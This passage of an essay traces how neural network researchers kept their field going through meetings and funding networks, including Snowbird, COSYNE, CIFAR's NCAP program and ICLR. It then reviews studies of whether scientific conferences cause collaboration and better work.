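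Simard and his colleagues published their paper at a conference on document analysis. They enlarged a training set of handwritten digits by adding slightly distorted copies of the images, and used a convolutional network without most of the usual refinements. Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that it got 0.4 percent of the digits wrong, a record, compared with 0.7 percent for a standard network. Most vision researchers took no notice of convolutional networks until nine years later.

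Rejection drove some people out of neural networks, but so did events that no conference could have prevented. LeCun finished the technical work on his cheque-reading system in 1996, the year AT&T broke itself up. The engineers who turned his research into products went to one company, he stayed with another, and the patents on convolutional networks went to a third, where nobody knew what a convolutional network was. He was "kind of depressed for a while". As a new head of department, he moved his group to compressing scanned documents for the Web, and he didn't return to neural networks until 2002.

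### The neuroscientists start their own meeting

Many neuroscientists at NIPS felt pushed aside as well. Anthony Zador, then a postdoctoral researcher in an experimental laboratory, writes in The Transmitter that by the mid-1990s the conference had moved to pure machine learning and increasingly treated neuroscience as an afterthought. Judging by titles, about 25 of the 152 papers in 2000 (a sixth) were about real brains or nerve cells, compared with about a fifth in 1987. Peter Dayan and the physicist William Bialek had five each. Neuroscientists had therefore kept most of their share of the papers, but fewer people at the conference may have been interested in them.

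Zador responded with a meeting called Neural Information and Coding, first held in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in 1996. He modelled it on Snowbird, making it small and invitation-only, with good skiing. He wanted to get theorists and experimentalists talking, and he thought the main obstacle was language, especially equations, which shut out anyone without the mathematics. He guessed that theorists would tolerate biological jargon more readily than experimentalists would tolerate algebra, so he gave experimentalists more of the talks. He thinks this helped the meeting succeed, as did the location, where lift tickets were cheap enough for the struggling postdocs who organised and attended it.

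By the early 2000s enough people had heard of the meeting to want an open version. The first COSYNE (Computational and Systems Neuroscience) drew 200 participants to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 2004. A year later the organisers adopted the NIPS format, including workshops at a ski resort. At first they had no foundation like Posner's backing them. Zador signed a hotel contract and only later realised that he could have owed up to $100,000 of his own money if too few people had come.

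Since 2008, a theorist and an experimentalist have chaired COSYNE together each year. It now has more than 1,000 participants, and the organisers limit its size so that everyone can still hear the same talks. Zador, a founder of COSYNE, says theorists and experimentalists understand each other far better than they did, and gives the conference "perhaps" a small part of the credit.

The neuroscientists added a small meeting where their subject came first, but they kept publishing at NIPS. Zador had two papers there in 1995 and another in 2000, and Alexandre Pouget, who helped him run both new meetings, had papers there in the same two years.

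### What Snowbird still offered

Connectionists already had a meeting of that sort in Snowbird, which still took place every year, mostly under Larry Jackel of Bell Labs. Its organisers chose who attended, so an anonymous reviewer who disliked neural networks couldn't keep anyone out. That was probably its main value to researchers whose papers kept being rejected in the lean years after 1995. LeCun and Bengio later ran its successor. But LeCun doesn't say what he got from Snowbird in the late 1990s, when he had left the field, and its importance is easy to overstate.

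LeCun does remember Snowbird helping a rival approach. Michael Jordan, who was advising the organisers, suggested inviting David Heckerman, David Spiegelhalter and others who worked on Bayesian networks to teach everyone else about them. At that point experts mostly built these networks by hand. LeCun traces the idea of training them from data to this "collision between the two communities", and considers it quite impactful, although he found the subject a tangent himself. Snowbird was a closed meeting of the founders' friends, but rival ideas were welcome there, so it doesn't fit Crane's picture of a sect-like "school" well.

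### Did NIPS fail its founders?

As a place to publish, NIPS served connectionists badly for about ten years. Bengio's students avoided neural networks because they expected unfavorable reviews, and as late as 2007 the conference rejected a workshop on deep learning.

The founders of NIPS never meant it to focus on one method, and they deliberately recruited physicists, engineers and biologists. Cohn (1995), in *NIPS*95 Registration Info Available*, listed the intended audience as neuroscientists, engineers, computer scientists, cognitive scientists, physicists and mathematicians. The announcement from NIPS (2001) added statisticians. *Timeline* found that no topic at the conference disappeared completely between 1987 and 1999, while the number of topics kept growing.

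Connectionists also kept some influence over NIPS. Sue Becker and Richard Zemel, both former students of Hinton's, served on a committee for the 2001 conference, and Becker chaired it. In 2003 NIPS held a contest in selecting useful features from data, scored on a test set that the entrants couldn't see. Radford Neal, another former student of Hinton's, won it with Jianguo Zhang, using a group of neural networks trained by Bayesian methods. Their win showed people at the conference that neural networks could beat other methods in a fair test.

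IJCNN, the other big conference, kept neural networks as its subject throughout, so connectionists could publish there without having to justify their approach. But hardly anyone there needed persuading that networks were worth studying. The researchers who did need persuading were at NIPS, listening to the same talks as Hinton. As the broader conference, NIPS was probably more useful to the field in the end, even if it was unpleasant for connectionists at the time.

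This mostly hurt young researchers. Hinton could have his papers rejected for a year and still have a professorship and a reputation. A doctoral student with no papers accepted after three years had to think about getting a job, and in 2000 it made sense to learn kernel methods.

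## The Canadian network and the return of neural networks, 2004 to 2013

In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started paying for a small group of neural network researchers to meet, at a time when kernel methods were still the safe choice for a doctoral student in machine learning. Hinton directed the group, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP), and Bengio and LeCun were members. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students won the image-recognition contest that changed most other researchers' minds about neural networks. NCAP probably made the revival happen sooner, but it began near the end of the second lean period, and a group in Switzerland got some of the same results largely without it.

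### Fifteen people in a Vancouver hotel

Hinton had been a CIFAR fellow since 1987, when he moved to Toronto and joined the institute's first programme, on AI and robotics. He returned to Canada in 2001 after three years in London and took a new idea to CIFAR. Bengio and the computer vision researcher David Fleet were among those who made the proposal with him (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). They wanted to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build computers that learn in a similar way. CIFAR's *Our Story* dates Hinton's leadership of NCAP to early 2004.

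About 15 of them, including biologists and engineers, met at a Vancouver hotel with Mel Silverman of CIFAR, whose job was to recommend new programmes. As a physician, he had no stake in the argument over kernel methods, and he was impressed that the group went quiet when Hinton spoke. A panel of machine learning researchers might well have rejected the same proposal.

LeCun told Mitchell that the group had the "explicit purpose" of reviving the machine learning community's interest in neural networks. The proposal's stated aims were about vision and the brain, and LeCun was speaking some 20 years later, so he may have made the plan sound more deliberate than it was. Still, the members acted as if they wanted to win others over. They began calling their subject "deep learning" because "neural net" had become a joke. The new name covered any learning machine with several layers of processing.

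Membership was by invitation, apparently with no open competition for places. Sandusky names ten early members besides Hinton: Bengio, Fleet, LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. Five of them (LeCun, Welling, Salakhutdinov, Zemel and Frey) were current or former students or postdocs of Hinton's. NCAP therefore funded a network that largely existed already and added some people from outside it.

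### What the money paid for

CIFAR has no laboratories. Its researchers stay at their own universities, and the institute typically brings each programme's members together two or three times a year, according to an evaluation by Canada's industry ministry (ISED, 2017). That describes CIFAR's programmes in general between 2012 and 2016, and NCAP may have met on a slightly different schedule in its first years. Members also received some research money and could ask for more to try risky projects together.

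Press reports have put NCAP's budget at about 10 million Canadian dollars over ten years, or a million a year. CIFAR's own figures, which ISED (2022) published in an evaluation, begin in 2016, when the programme (by then called Learning in Machines & Brains) spent less, about $796,000. Spending peaked at $1.25 million in 2019.

The two figures may differ because the press figure includes overheads. In 2016 CIFAR also spent about $3.25 million on support for all its research programmes. The neural network programme accounted for 7.6 percent of direct programme spending, and the same share of the support costs is $246,000, which would bring its total to $1.04 million. NCAP may also have cost less in its early years, before deep learning was famous.

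On either figure, the funding was not enough to run laboratories. At the time of the 2017 evaluation, CIFAR had about 400 researchers in 14 programmes, or roughly 29 in each. If the neural network programme was of average size, $796,000 comes to about $28,000 per member, which would pay for flights, hotels and perhaps part of a student's stipend. Members needed other grants for their research, and 88 percent of the Canadian researchers in CIFAR's main programmes who answered ISED's survey also had money from the federal research councils.

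CIFAR could support an unpopular subject partly because it did not have to persuade federal officials that neural networks had a future. The federal government gave it $25 million over the five years from 2007–08, about a third of its revenue, and did not tie the grant to particular programmes, according to Industry Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2013).

CIFAR's programmes usually run for at least five years at a time, and a panel of outside researchers chosen by CIFAR reviews each one before renewal. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* page lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. The first review therefore came when neural networks were still unpopular, after the programme's members had published some promising results but well before they won any famous contest.

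ISED also asked CIFAR's researchers what would have happened without the institute's money. About a quarter (38 of 160) said their research would not have taken place. Another 63 percent said it might have gone ahead but would have suffered in scope, quality or timing. These answers are weak evidence about NCAP, because the survey covered all CIFAR's programmes between 2016 and 2021, only 30 percent of those invited replied, and funded researchers have a reason to say the money matters. If the answers are roughly right, CIFAR more often improves research than makes it possible.

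### The Toronto summer school

NCAP started a summer school in Toronto in 2005, modelled on the connectionist schools of 1986 to 1993. It lasted a week, and the organisers selected its 28 participants competitively.

The programmes for the next two years survive. CIAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2006) lists Hinton, LeCun, Sam Roweis, Kevin Murphy and Yair Weiss as the lecturers that August, along with talks by 17 students. (CIFAR was then abbreviated as CIAR.) Only two of the students' titles mention neural networks of any kind. Roweis and Murphy taught two of the five days, covering probabilistic models of the sort that had helped to displace neural networks at NIPS, so students also learned methods that reviewers elsewhere respected. The sect-like "schools" that Crane describes would probably not have given a rival approach that much time.

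A year later, neural networks were more prominent. Of the 21 talks in CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), six mention neural networks, Boltzmann machines or deep architectures in their titles. Others were about house prices, off-road robots and how the brain handles conflicting images in the two eyes. At least eight of the speakers came from Bengio's group in Montreal or LeCun's in New York. Students from both groups could spend most of a week with Hinton's students, which they probably had no other regular chance to do.

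One of the 2007 speakers was Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the winning network in 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI. He was already in Hinton's laboratory, so he didn't need a summer school in his own department to meet Hinton. The school had more to offer someone like Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, a student of LeCun's who spoke in 2006. He went on to Google and then to Facebook, which hired him to expand its work on deep learning a few months before it hired LeCun.

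The school still exists, as the Deep Learning + Reinforcement Learning Summer School, and had more than 2,700 alumni by 2024, an average of about 135 a year and nearly five times the size of the first class. Most attended when neural networks were already the main approach in AI, so the total is weak evidence of what the school did for the field during its slump.

### Training one layer at a time

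NCAP's best-known early result was a way to train networks with many layers. Backpropagation had trouble with them because the error signal tended to fade as it passed back through the layers. Many networks used units whose output follows the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of this curve at each unit it passes back through. If a unit's incoming total is 1, the slope is 0.42. After six layers of such units, the signal is down to 0.42⁶, or about half of one percent of its original size. This leaves aside the weights, which can also shrink or enlarge the signal. The layers nearest the input then learn very slowly.

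In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got around this by training one layer at a time. The first layer adjusts its weights on unlabelled examples, such as images, until its units capture enough of each image to reconstruct it fairly well. Its outputs then become the training data for the second layer, which learns in the same way, and so on. By the end every layer does something useful, so backpropagation only has to make small corrections using the labelled examples.

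Bengio and three of his students, Pascal Lamblin, Dan Popovici and Hugo Larochelle, studied the method in a paper at NIPS that December and showed that it also worked with other kinds of layer. Both papers are among those CIFAR singles out on its *Learning in Machines & Brains* page.

NCAP's meetings may have helped Montreal to follow Toronto so quickly, but the author lists don't settle it, because neither paper has an author from the other city. The summer school came too late to prompt Bengio's paper, since NIPS submissions were due in June and the school was in August. But Nicolas Le Roux, another of Bengio's students, used his talk at the school to discuss the theory of Hinton's new networks, so people in Montreal were clearly studying them closely within months. The idea most likely reached Bengio through a draft or a conversation at an NCAP meeting, though a draft could have reached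 him by e-mail without any network.

Members' joint papers don't help much either, because these collaborations mostly followed older friendships. Hinton lists two papers from 2006 with Welling, who had been his postdoc. Bengio and LeCun, who had been colleagues at Bell Labs in the 1990s, wrote a chapter in 2007 on the case for deep networks.

The method turned out to be unnecessary. LeCun told Mitchell that the members were "obsessed" with learning from unlabelled data and were surprised to find that backpropagation, with a few tricks, could train the whole network at once. One trick was the rectified unit, which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 when the input is positive, so an error signal can pass back through six such units without fading.

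LeCun's, Hinton's and Bengio's groups each published work on rectified units between 2009 and 2011. This work is better evidence than the 2006 papers that the research network was functioning, since three laboratories in different cities were testing much the same fix at the same time. The 2006 method was still useful at the time, because it gave people a reason to try deep networks again and gave CIFAR's reviewers work to evaluate in 2008.

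### The rejected workshop of 2007

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio proposed an official workshop on deep learning for NIPS in 2007, but the workshop organisers turned it down. The three held the meeting anyway, with funding from CIFAR, from 2:00 to 5:30 p.m. on Thursday 6 December, between the end of the main conference in Vancouver and the start of the official workshops in Whistler. Anyone could attend for free by registering separately.

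NIPS advertised the "Deep Learning Satellite Meeting" on its *Neuro-Thursday* page to everyone at the conference, and a free bus took the audience on to Whistler afterwards. LeCun calls the meeting a "pirate workshop", which makes it sound more rebellious than it was.

LeCun presents the rejection as part of the general hostility to neural networks. *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, a blog post from the time, gives a more ordinary explanation, that there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two days. One reader asked in a comment why the organisers had turned this workshop down, and got no answer. Both explanations could be right, because organisers who are short of space are likely to drop the subject that interests them least.

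LeCun remembers that hundreds of people came to the 2007 meeting and that it marked the rebirth of the community. His figure may be inflated, because an official NIPS workshop on the same subject three years later drew just over 150 people, which its organisers considered very successful. But hundreds could have come, since the 2007 meeting was free and its audience was already in Vancouver with few other sessions to attend that afternoon. Being left out of the official programme may have helped attendance, because an official workshop would have competed with all the others.

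LeCun says that from about 2007 or 2008, papers on neural networks started going to reviewers who knew something about them, and this probably mattered more than attendance. If a conference assigned each paper three reviewers at random and 5 percent of reviewers understood neural networks, a paper would have a 14 percent chance of getting at least one who did. If 20 percent understood them, the chance would be 49 percent. Real conferences try to match papers to reviewers, so the odds were better in both cases, but a fairly small group of converts could still make a big difference.

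### From workshops to ICLR

After 2007, deep learning had a workshop at a major conference nearly every year. Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Salakhutdinov and Kai Yu of NEC Laboratories ran one at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Montreal in June 2009. In their call for papers (ICML, 2009), they referred readers to the 2007 meeting and asked for work on how deep networks related to kernel methods. For the 2011 NIPS workshop, the organisers listed "critiques of deep learning" as a subject for the panels, along with whether networks needed so many layers (NeurIPS, *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*). This was an improvement on Snowbird in 1986, where Widrow had found nobody very critical.

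The clearest link between one of these workshops and a result is in speech recognition. Li Deng and Dong Yu of Microsoft organised a workshop on the subject with Hinton at NIPS in December 2009. Two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, worked at Microsoft the following year. In 2012 researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper showing that deep networks had beaten the standard way of modelling speech sounds. Deng and Hinton must already have been in touch to plan the workshop, but it gave other speech researchers an early look at the method.

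Computer vision was slower to change. In late 2011 LeCun's group submitted a paper to CVPR, the main vision conference, on a convolutional network that labelled every pixel in an image with the object it belonged to. LeCun says the network matched the best results and ran 50 times faster than its nearest rival. All three reviewers were very negative, mostly because they had never heard of convolutional networks and didn't believe an unknown method could do so well. ICML accepted the paper. Four years of workshops at machine learning conferences had evidently done little to inform vision reviewers, who went to different conferences.

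LeCun and Bengio ran the workshop that had succeeded Snowbird. In May 2013 they replaced it with an open conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which first met in Scottsdale, Arizona. A "representation" here is the set of features that a network learns to extract from its data.

ICLR used open review. Authors posted their papers publicly before acceptance, and the conference assigned anonymous reviewers, whose reports appeared online beside the papers. Anyone else could comment, and the authors could reply and post a revised version. If a reviewer dismissed a method without knowing what it was, experts could see the review and respond.

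Open review doesn't prevent mistakes. In ICLR's first year, reviewers rejected the paper on word2vec, which became one of the field's most widely used methods for representing words as lists of numbers. The paper appeared only in the workshop track. But the reviewers' reports were public, so other people could judge their reasons. Reviewers could also see authors' names, which probably favoured famous laboratories. ICLR began hiding the names for its 2018 conference.

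ICLR began too late to contribute to the revival, because by May 2013 Hinton's group had already won its contest and Google had hired him. NIPS had grown to roughly 2,000 participants by 2013, about three times the attendance of its first meeting. By 2019, renamed NeurIPS, it had about 13,000. Press reports put attendance in 2025 at about 26,000, with the conference split between San Diego and Mexico City.

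### Did the network keep the field alive?

Individual researchers usually get more credit than any organisation for keeping neural network research alive. In 2015 the *Toronto Star* reported that anyone in machine learning, when asked what had sustained this research, would probably name Hinton, Bengio or LeCun (ArnoldIT's *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day* (2015)). All three were in NCAP, so the network tends to get credit too.

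Neural network research was small and unpopular when NCAP started in 2004. Sutskever remembers about ten students in Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s, when jobs and funding were scarce. "We were outsiders," he told Toronto Life. But there is little sign that the field was about to disappear. About nine of the eleven lean years after 1995 were already over. Hinton and Bengio had kept working on neural networks, and LeCun had gone back to them. All three had, or were about to have, permanent university posts.

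NCAP may still have helped the field recover faster. ISED's evaluators warned in 2017 that it is hard to credit CIFAR with particular results, because other bodies pay for most of its members' work. At least three rival explanations or apparent counterexamples also cast doubt on NCAP's importance to the revival.

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest trained on about 1.2 million labelled images, some 170 times as many as LeCun had at Bell Labs in 1988. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors and would have taken most of a year on hardware 50 times slower. Fei-Fei Li's group, which had no part in NCAP, built the image collection, and the processors came from the video game industry. Even with the NCAP meetings, deep networks quite possibly could not have won such a contest before about 2010.

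Graphics processors and labelled images were available to everybody, but only a few groups used them to train deep networks, and NCAP's members were among the first. Ng's group at Stanford reported in 2009 that graphics processors could train some deep networks up to 70 times faster. Hinton's students made CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 labelled images named after their funder, which CIFAR describes as a world standard. Hardware and data therefore largely explain the timing of the revival, while NCAP helps to explain why these researchers were ready for it.

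Having an organisation was not enough to revive the field. The International Neural Network Society had a journal and a share in a large annual conference, while NCAP had a few dozen members at most, yet the society's members did not, as a group, bring neural networks back into the mainstream.

The society did give neural network researchers somewhere to publish throughout the lean years, and in 2011 its conference hosted one of the first striking victories for deep networks. But NCAP's members kept taking their work to the sceptics at NIPS and ICML, and this difference in tactics may explain much of NCAP's success. NCAP may also simply have had stronger researchers, in which case its success is better evidence about whom to invite to a research network than about how to organise one.

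The hardest case for NCAP's supporters is Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, which worked largely outside the network. In 2010 his group trained a large, ordinary network on a graphics processor with plain backpropagation, without training it one layer at a time. It got 0.35 percent of handwritten digits wrong, slightly better than the 0.4 percent Simard and his colleagues achieved in 2003. The following year the group won the IJCNN traffic-sign recognition contest with an error rate of about 0.5 percent. People got slightly more than 1 percent of the same images wrong, and an entry from LeCun's group finished behind both.

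The two sides had some contact. Alex Graves, who had been Schmidhuber's doctoral student, moved to Toronto and in 2013 published a paper on speech recognition with Hinton and Mohamed. The paper used a type of network that Schmidhuber had helped to invent in the 1990s, and CIFAR now lists the paper among its programme's selected papers. Schmidhuber also had support, from a stable institute and years of research grants, so his success shows only that the support didn't have to come from NCAP.

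But his group's victories had much less effect on other researchers. The rest of the field could easily ignore a traffic-sign contest at a neural network conference, whereas vision researchers regarded the 2012 contest as a serious test. When Alex Krizhevsky presented the winning network at a workshop in Florence that autumn, the room was packed, and LeCun thinks only a handful of people there knew what a convolutional network was. By 2014, he says, it was hard to get a paper into CVPR without using one.

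Without NCAP, somebody would probably still have trained a large convolutional network on those images fairly soon. The images were public, the processors were cheap, and the Swiss group already had most of the method working in 2011. A delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess. It could have been longer if the absence of the summer schools and the 2007 meeting had led far fewer students to work on neural networks.

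## What controlled studies show about scientific meetings

Nobody can check the guess that neural networks would have returned one to three years later without NCAP, because there was only one NCAP and one revival. For a few other scientific meetings, a storm, a lottery or a scheduling program determined who met whom, so economists and sociologists could compare people who met with similar people who didn't. Their studies show fairly convincingly that meetings lead to collaborations that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The evidence that meetings improve the work is weaker, and there is no causal evidence on whether they keep a declining field alive.

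Simply comparing people who go to conferences with people who don't is nearly useless for measuring what conferences do. Those who go probably already publish more and know more people, and some go because they are looking for collaborators. The summer schools' distinguished alumni prove little for the same reason.

### A cancelled conference

In August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, could identify who would have attended. They measured how often those people later wrote papers together, and compared this with the same figure for the association's 2009 to 2011 meetings. To account for changes across political science, they did the same for a similar Midwest conference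 held every April. The two series together included 17,467 academics.

About 15 percent of participants normally went on to write with somebody else from the same conference. The cancellation cut this by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 16 percent. The collaborations that disappeared were mostly between people at different institutions. By a simple count, 76 pairs of co-authors went missing out of about 8.8 million possible pairs. (Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reported this as 76 lost papers, but a paper by three participants counts as three pairs.)

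However, Campos and colleagues found no detectable fall in the total number of papers published by these people, who seem to have found other co-authors. The meeting therefore affected whom they worked with more than how much they produced. Departments also interview job candidates at the association's meeting, which might have affected later collaborations, but the share of candidates who found academic posts that year was the same as in the years before and after.

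This result may not apply to the connectionists, mainly because political science was a large, healthy field. Somebody who missed the New Orleans meeting could go to another conference a few months later. Connectionists in the 1970s usually couldn't, so a meeting like the one in La Jolla may have made a bigger difference than 16 percent.

### Ninety minutes at Harvard

The study with the cleanest design is a randomized experiment by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. Harvard Medical School offered $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The researchers randomly assigned the 402 participants to 12 rooms. In each room, people spent 90 minutes looking at posters of one another's ideas. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with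 all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information.

Of the pairs in the same room, 0.28 percent applied for a grant together, 75 percent more than the 0.16 percent of pairs in different rooms. That is a large effect for an hour and a half spent among people who already worked in the same city and mostly for the same few hospitals.

But the result depends on only 19 pairs from the same rooms who applied together, and about 11 of them would probably have done so anyway. It is statistically significant at the 5 or 10 percent level, depending on the model. Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers scored these applications about the same as the others, but didn't track what anybody published. Two-thirds of all applications included only one person from the events, so most applicants found their partners elsewhere.

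### A week at a Gordon conference

The Gordon Research Conferences are probably the closest of these meetings to Snowbird. Between 80 and 150 scientists, selected from those who apply, spend a week at a remote site on one topic, with free time in the afternoons. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, followed 1,254 attendees of 15 Gordon conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two biologists who hadn't gone but had a similar speciality and publication record.

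Chai and Freeman had wanted to compare the people who went with people who were accepted but didn't go, which would have been a much fairer test, but they couldn't because of the organiser's privacy concerns. Instead they predicted who would attend from career stage, distance to the site and similarity to the typical participant, and used the predictions in place of actual attendance. This works only if those three things affect collaboration solely through attendance, which is doubtful. Chai and Freeman themselves expect people who live near a site to help with the organising and get to know more of the participants.

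After the conference, joint work with other participants rose by 9.4 percent for people who had never written a paper with anyone there, and by 19.5 percent for people who had. (These are changes in the yearly number of joint papers plus one. For someone starting from zero, 9.4 percent is very roughly half a joint paper over five years.) But for all participants together, the estimate was a fall of 1.8 percent, indistinguishable from zero. A rise in both groups is odd when the combined estimate shows none, and this makes the separate results look fragile.

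Correcting for self-selection also made a large difference. Without the correction, people with no earlier ties appeared to collaborate with other participants about ten times as much as the matched biologists did. A conference organiser who only counted the collaborations that started at a meeting would get a similarly inflated figure, and most histories of the connectionist meetings contain such a count at best.

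### Assigned groups at Scialog

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), an American foundation, runs three-day meetings called Scialogs for about 50 early-career and 10 senior scientists. A computer program sorts them into discussion groups. At the end they form teams of two to four, write proposals, and compete for a few grants.

*Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied four of these meetings. Among pairs who hadn't known each other, sharing a small session of three or four people multiplied the chance of writing a proposal together by 8.7. The scheduling program didn't assign people at random, because it was designed to mix disciplines and separate people who already had connections. But it produced many almost equally good schedules, and the organisers could have picked any of them.

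For one meeting, Zajdela and colleagues calculated how much time the eventual collaborators would have spent together under 2,500 of these schedules. The collaborators had actually spent more time together than they would have under more than 99 percent of the alternatives, and the few exceptions all had the same small groups as the real schedule. If sharing a group had no effect, the real schedule should have ranked somewhere in the middle.

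This is good evidence that small groups influence who teams up with whom. It is weaker evidence about whether people team up at all, since everyone had come to write a proposal and had three days to find a partner. The time people had spent together made no difference to whether their proposal won funding.

In a newer analysis of the same four meetings, *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, Zajdela and Landry (2026) found that 52 of about 114,000 possible trios wrote a proposal together. Half an hour of conversation among all three members in a group of their own was associated with about 22 times higher odds of a joint proposal, compared with 2.4 times higher odds for the same amount of contact between only two of them. Zajdela and Landry don't present these figures as causal, and the estimates will be imprecise with only 52 trios, but they fit the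 older result that very small groups matter most.

### What the percentages mean for 60 people

A workshop of 60 people has 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 possible pairs. At the Harvard rate for people in different rooms (0.16 percent), about 3 of those pairs would apply for a grant together without the workshop. A 75 percent increase would raise that to about 5, so the workshop would produce about two extra joint applications. The Harvard estimate is so imprecise that the true number could be anywhere from zero to four or five.

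Sharing a room leads to more collaborations when everyone works on the same subject. Among pairs of Harvard researchers in the same clinical speciality, 0.94 percent applied together if they had shared a room, compared with 0.35 percent if they had been in different rooms. In a group of 60 people, those rates would produce about 17 collaborations instead of 6. A connectionist workshop was closer to this same-subject case, but the higher rate is based on only 11 pairs that applied together.

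The same percentage increase in collaboration can be tiny or large in absolute terms, depending on how often people would have worked together anyway. That baseline rate differs by a factor of about a thousand across these studies.

| Setting | Share of pairs who worked together | Pairs in a workshop of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Political science conference, 2009 | 0.006% | 0.1 |
| Harvard, different rooms | 0.16% | 3 |
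| Harvard, different rooms, same speciality | 0.35% | 6 |
| Four Scialogs | 3.5% to 6.3% | 62 to 112 |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A published paper takes years of work, while a Scialog proposal takes a few hours and is the purpose of the meeting. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues also point out in *Engineering Serendipity* that most chance encounters between scientists probably don't lead to joint work, which needs trust, compatible schedules and people who get along.

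Two extra collaborations for 60 plane tickets may be a better return than the count suggests, because collaborations aren't equally valuable. Hinton and LeCun were one of hundreds or thousands of possible pairs at the French conference where they met. An average from Harvard or New Orleans can't show how often a meeting produces a pair like that.

### Whether the work gets better

Of the studies that measured joint work, only the one on the cancelled conference found any sign of a difference in quality. When people from the cancelled meeting did publish together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower, on a list of 149, than joint papers by people whose conference took place. Campos and colleagues think conferences help people find better-matched co-authors outside their own institution and circle. They also tested whether a chance to discuss a paper face to face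 improved it, and found no sign that it did.

There is better evidence that meetings get people to notice work. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the same hurricane and 29,000 papers, and found that presenting a paper raised its chance of getting at least one citation within four years by five percentage points. *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) used timetable clashes at 25 computer science conferences, which forced people to choose between talks they wanted to hear. People were more likely to cite a paper later if they had been free to see the talk, even though all the papers were online.

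Scientists who sit together on US National Institutes of Health grant panels also start citing each other more, according to *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, and the effect lasts up to ten years. It is stronger for pairs who have met more often, so it comes from more than learning each other's names.

Citations measure attention, and mistaken work gets cited too. But attention is useful in a small field, where even someone searching as hard as the young LeCun could overlook active researchers.

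The First World War almost stopped contact between scientists in Britain, France and the United States and those in Germany and Austria. After it ended, the Allies kept German and Austrian scientists out of international associations and conferences until the mid-1920s. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists whose fields had relied heavily on the best research from the other side with scientists whose fields had relied on it less. The first group's output declined more, as measured by papers in leading journals, new scientific terms and work that earned Nobel nominations. The decline was about twice as large for those who had depended on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 percent.

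The evidence from the war and the boycott is about as close as anyone has come to showing that isolation makes science worse. But both interrupted journals, letters and visits as well as conferences, so the result can't be attributed to conferences. A field that lost only its meetings today would still have e-mail and free papers, much as connectionists had their mailing list and Neuroprose after 1990.

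### In person or by video

Any group that might lose its travel budget has a practical reason to ask whether people need to be in the same room. The best experiment on this is *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (Brucks and Levav, 2022). Brucks and Levav put 602 people into pairs at random and asked each pair to invent new uses for an everyday product, either in the same room or by video. They repeated the test with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company in five countries. The pairs on video came up with fewer creative ideas but were no worse at choosing which idea to pursue. The sessions were short, and few of these pairs were scientists with years of shared knowledge to draw on.

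In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) studied about 20 million papers and 4 million patents. Teams spread over several cities were less likely to produce work that displaced what came before, and their members were more likely to divide up technical tasks than to plan the research together. The researchers did not assign teams at random, though, and a team may be scattered because its project needs several specialised laboratories.

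The most recent large study has the same weakness. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) followed 1.6 million preprints from 2000 onwards. After the pandemic started, the average distance between co-authors increased sharply, and papers received fewer citations in their first year. They suspect that scientists missed unplanned in-person conversations. That is possible, but the study compares the periods before and after the pandemic started, and much else changed in 2020. The distance between co-authors also rose fastest from 2021, when people were starting to meet again, although the time it takes to write papers could explain the delay.

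The evidence on conferences is mixed. Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money?* (2022) reported that assigned sessions at Scialog conferences produced collaborations equally well online and in person. The same research group then compared five virtual meetings with four in-person ones in *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), using more than 12,000 pairs of scientists. Daniel Abrams, one of the group's leaders, had once wondered whether conferences had any value beyond tourism. In McCormick School of Engineering's *Study reveals why in person conferences still matter in a virtual world* (2025), he said there is strong evidence that they build community and lead to new collaborations. But the pandemic determined which meetings were held online, so the virtual participants differed from the in-person ones in more than the format of their meetings.

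Working from home may also help people stay in their jobs. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports an experiment at the Chinese travel company Trip.com in which about half of 1,612 employees could work from home two days a week. Their quit rate was a third lower than that of the other employees, and their performance reviews over the next two years were no worse. A scattered group could reasonably use video for routine work and save its travel money for when people are choosing problems and partners.

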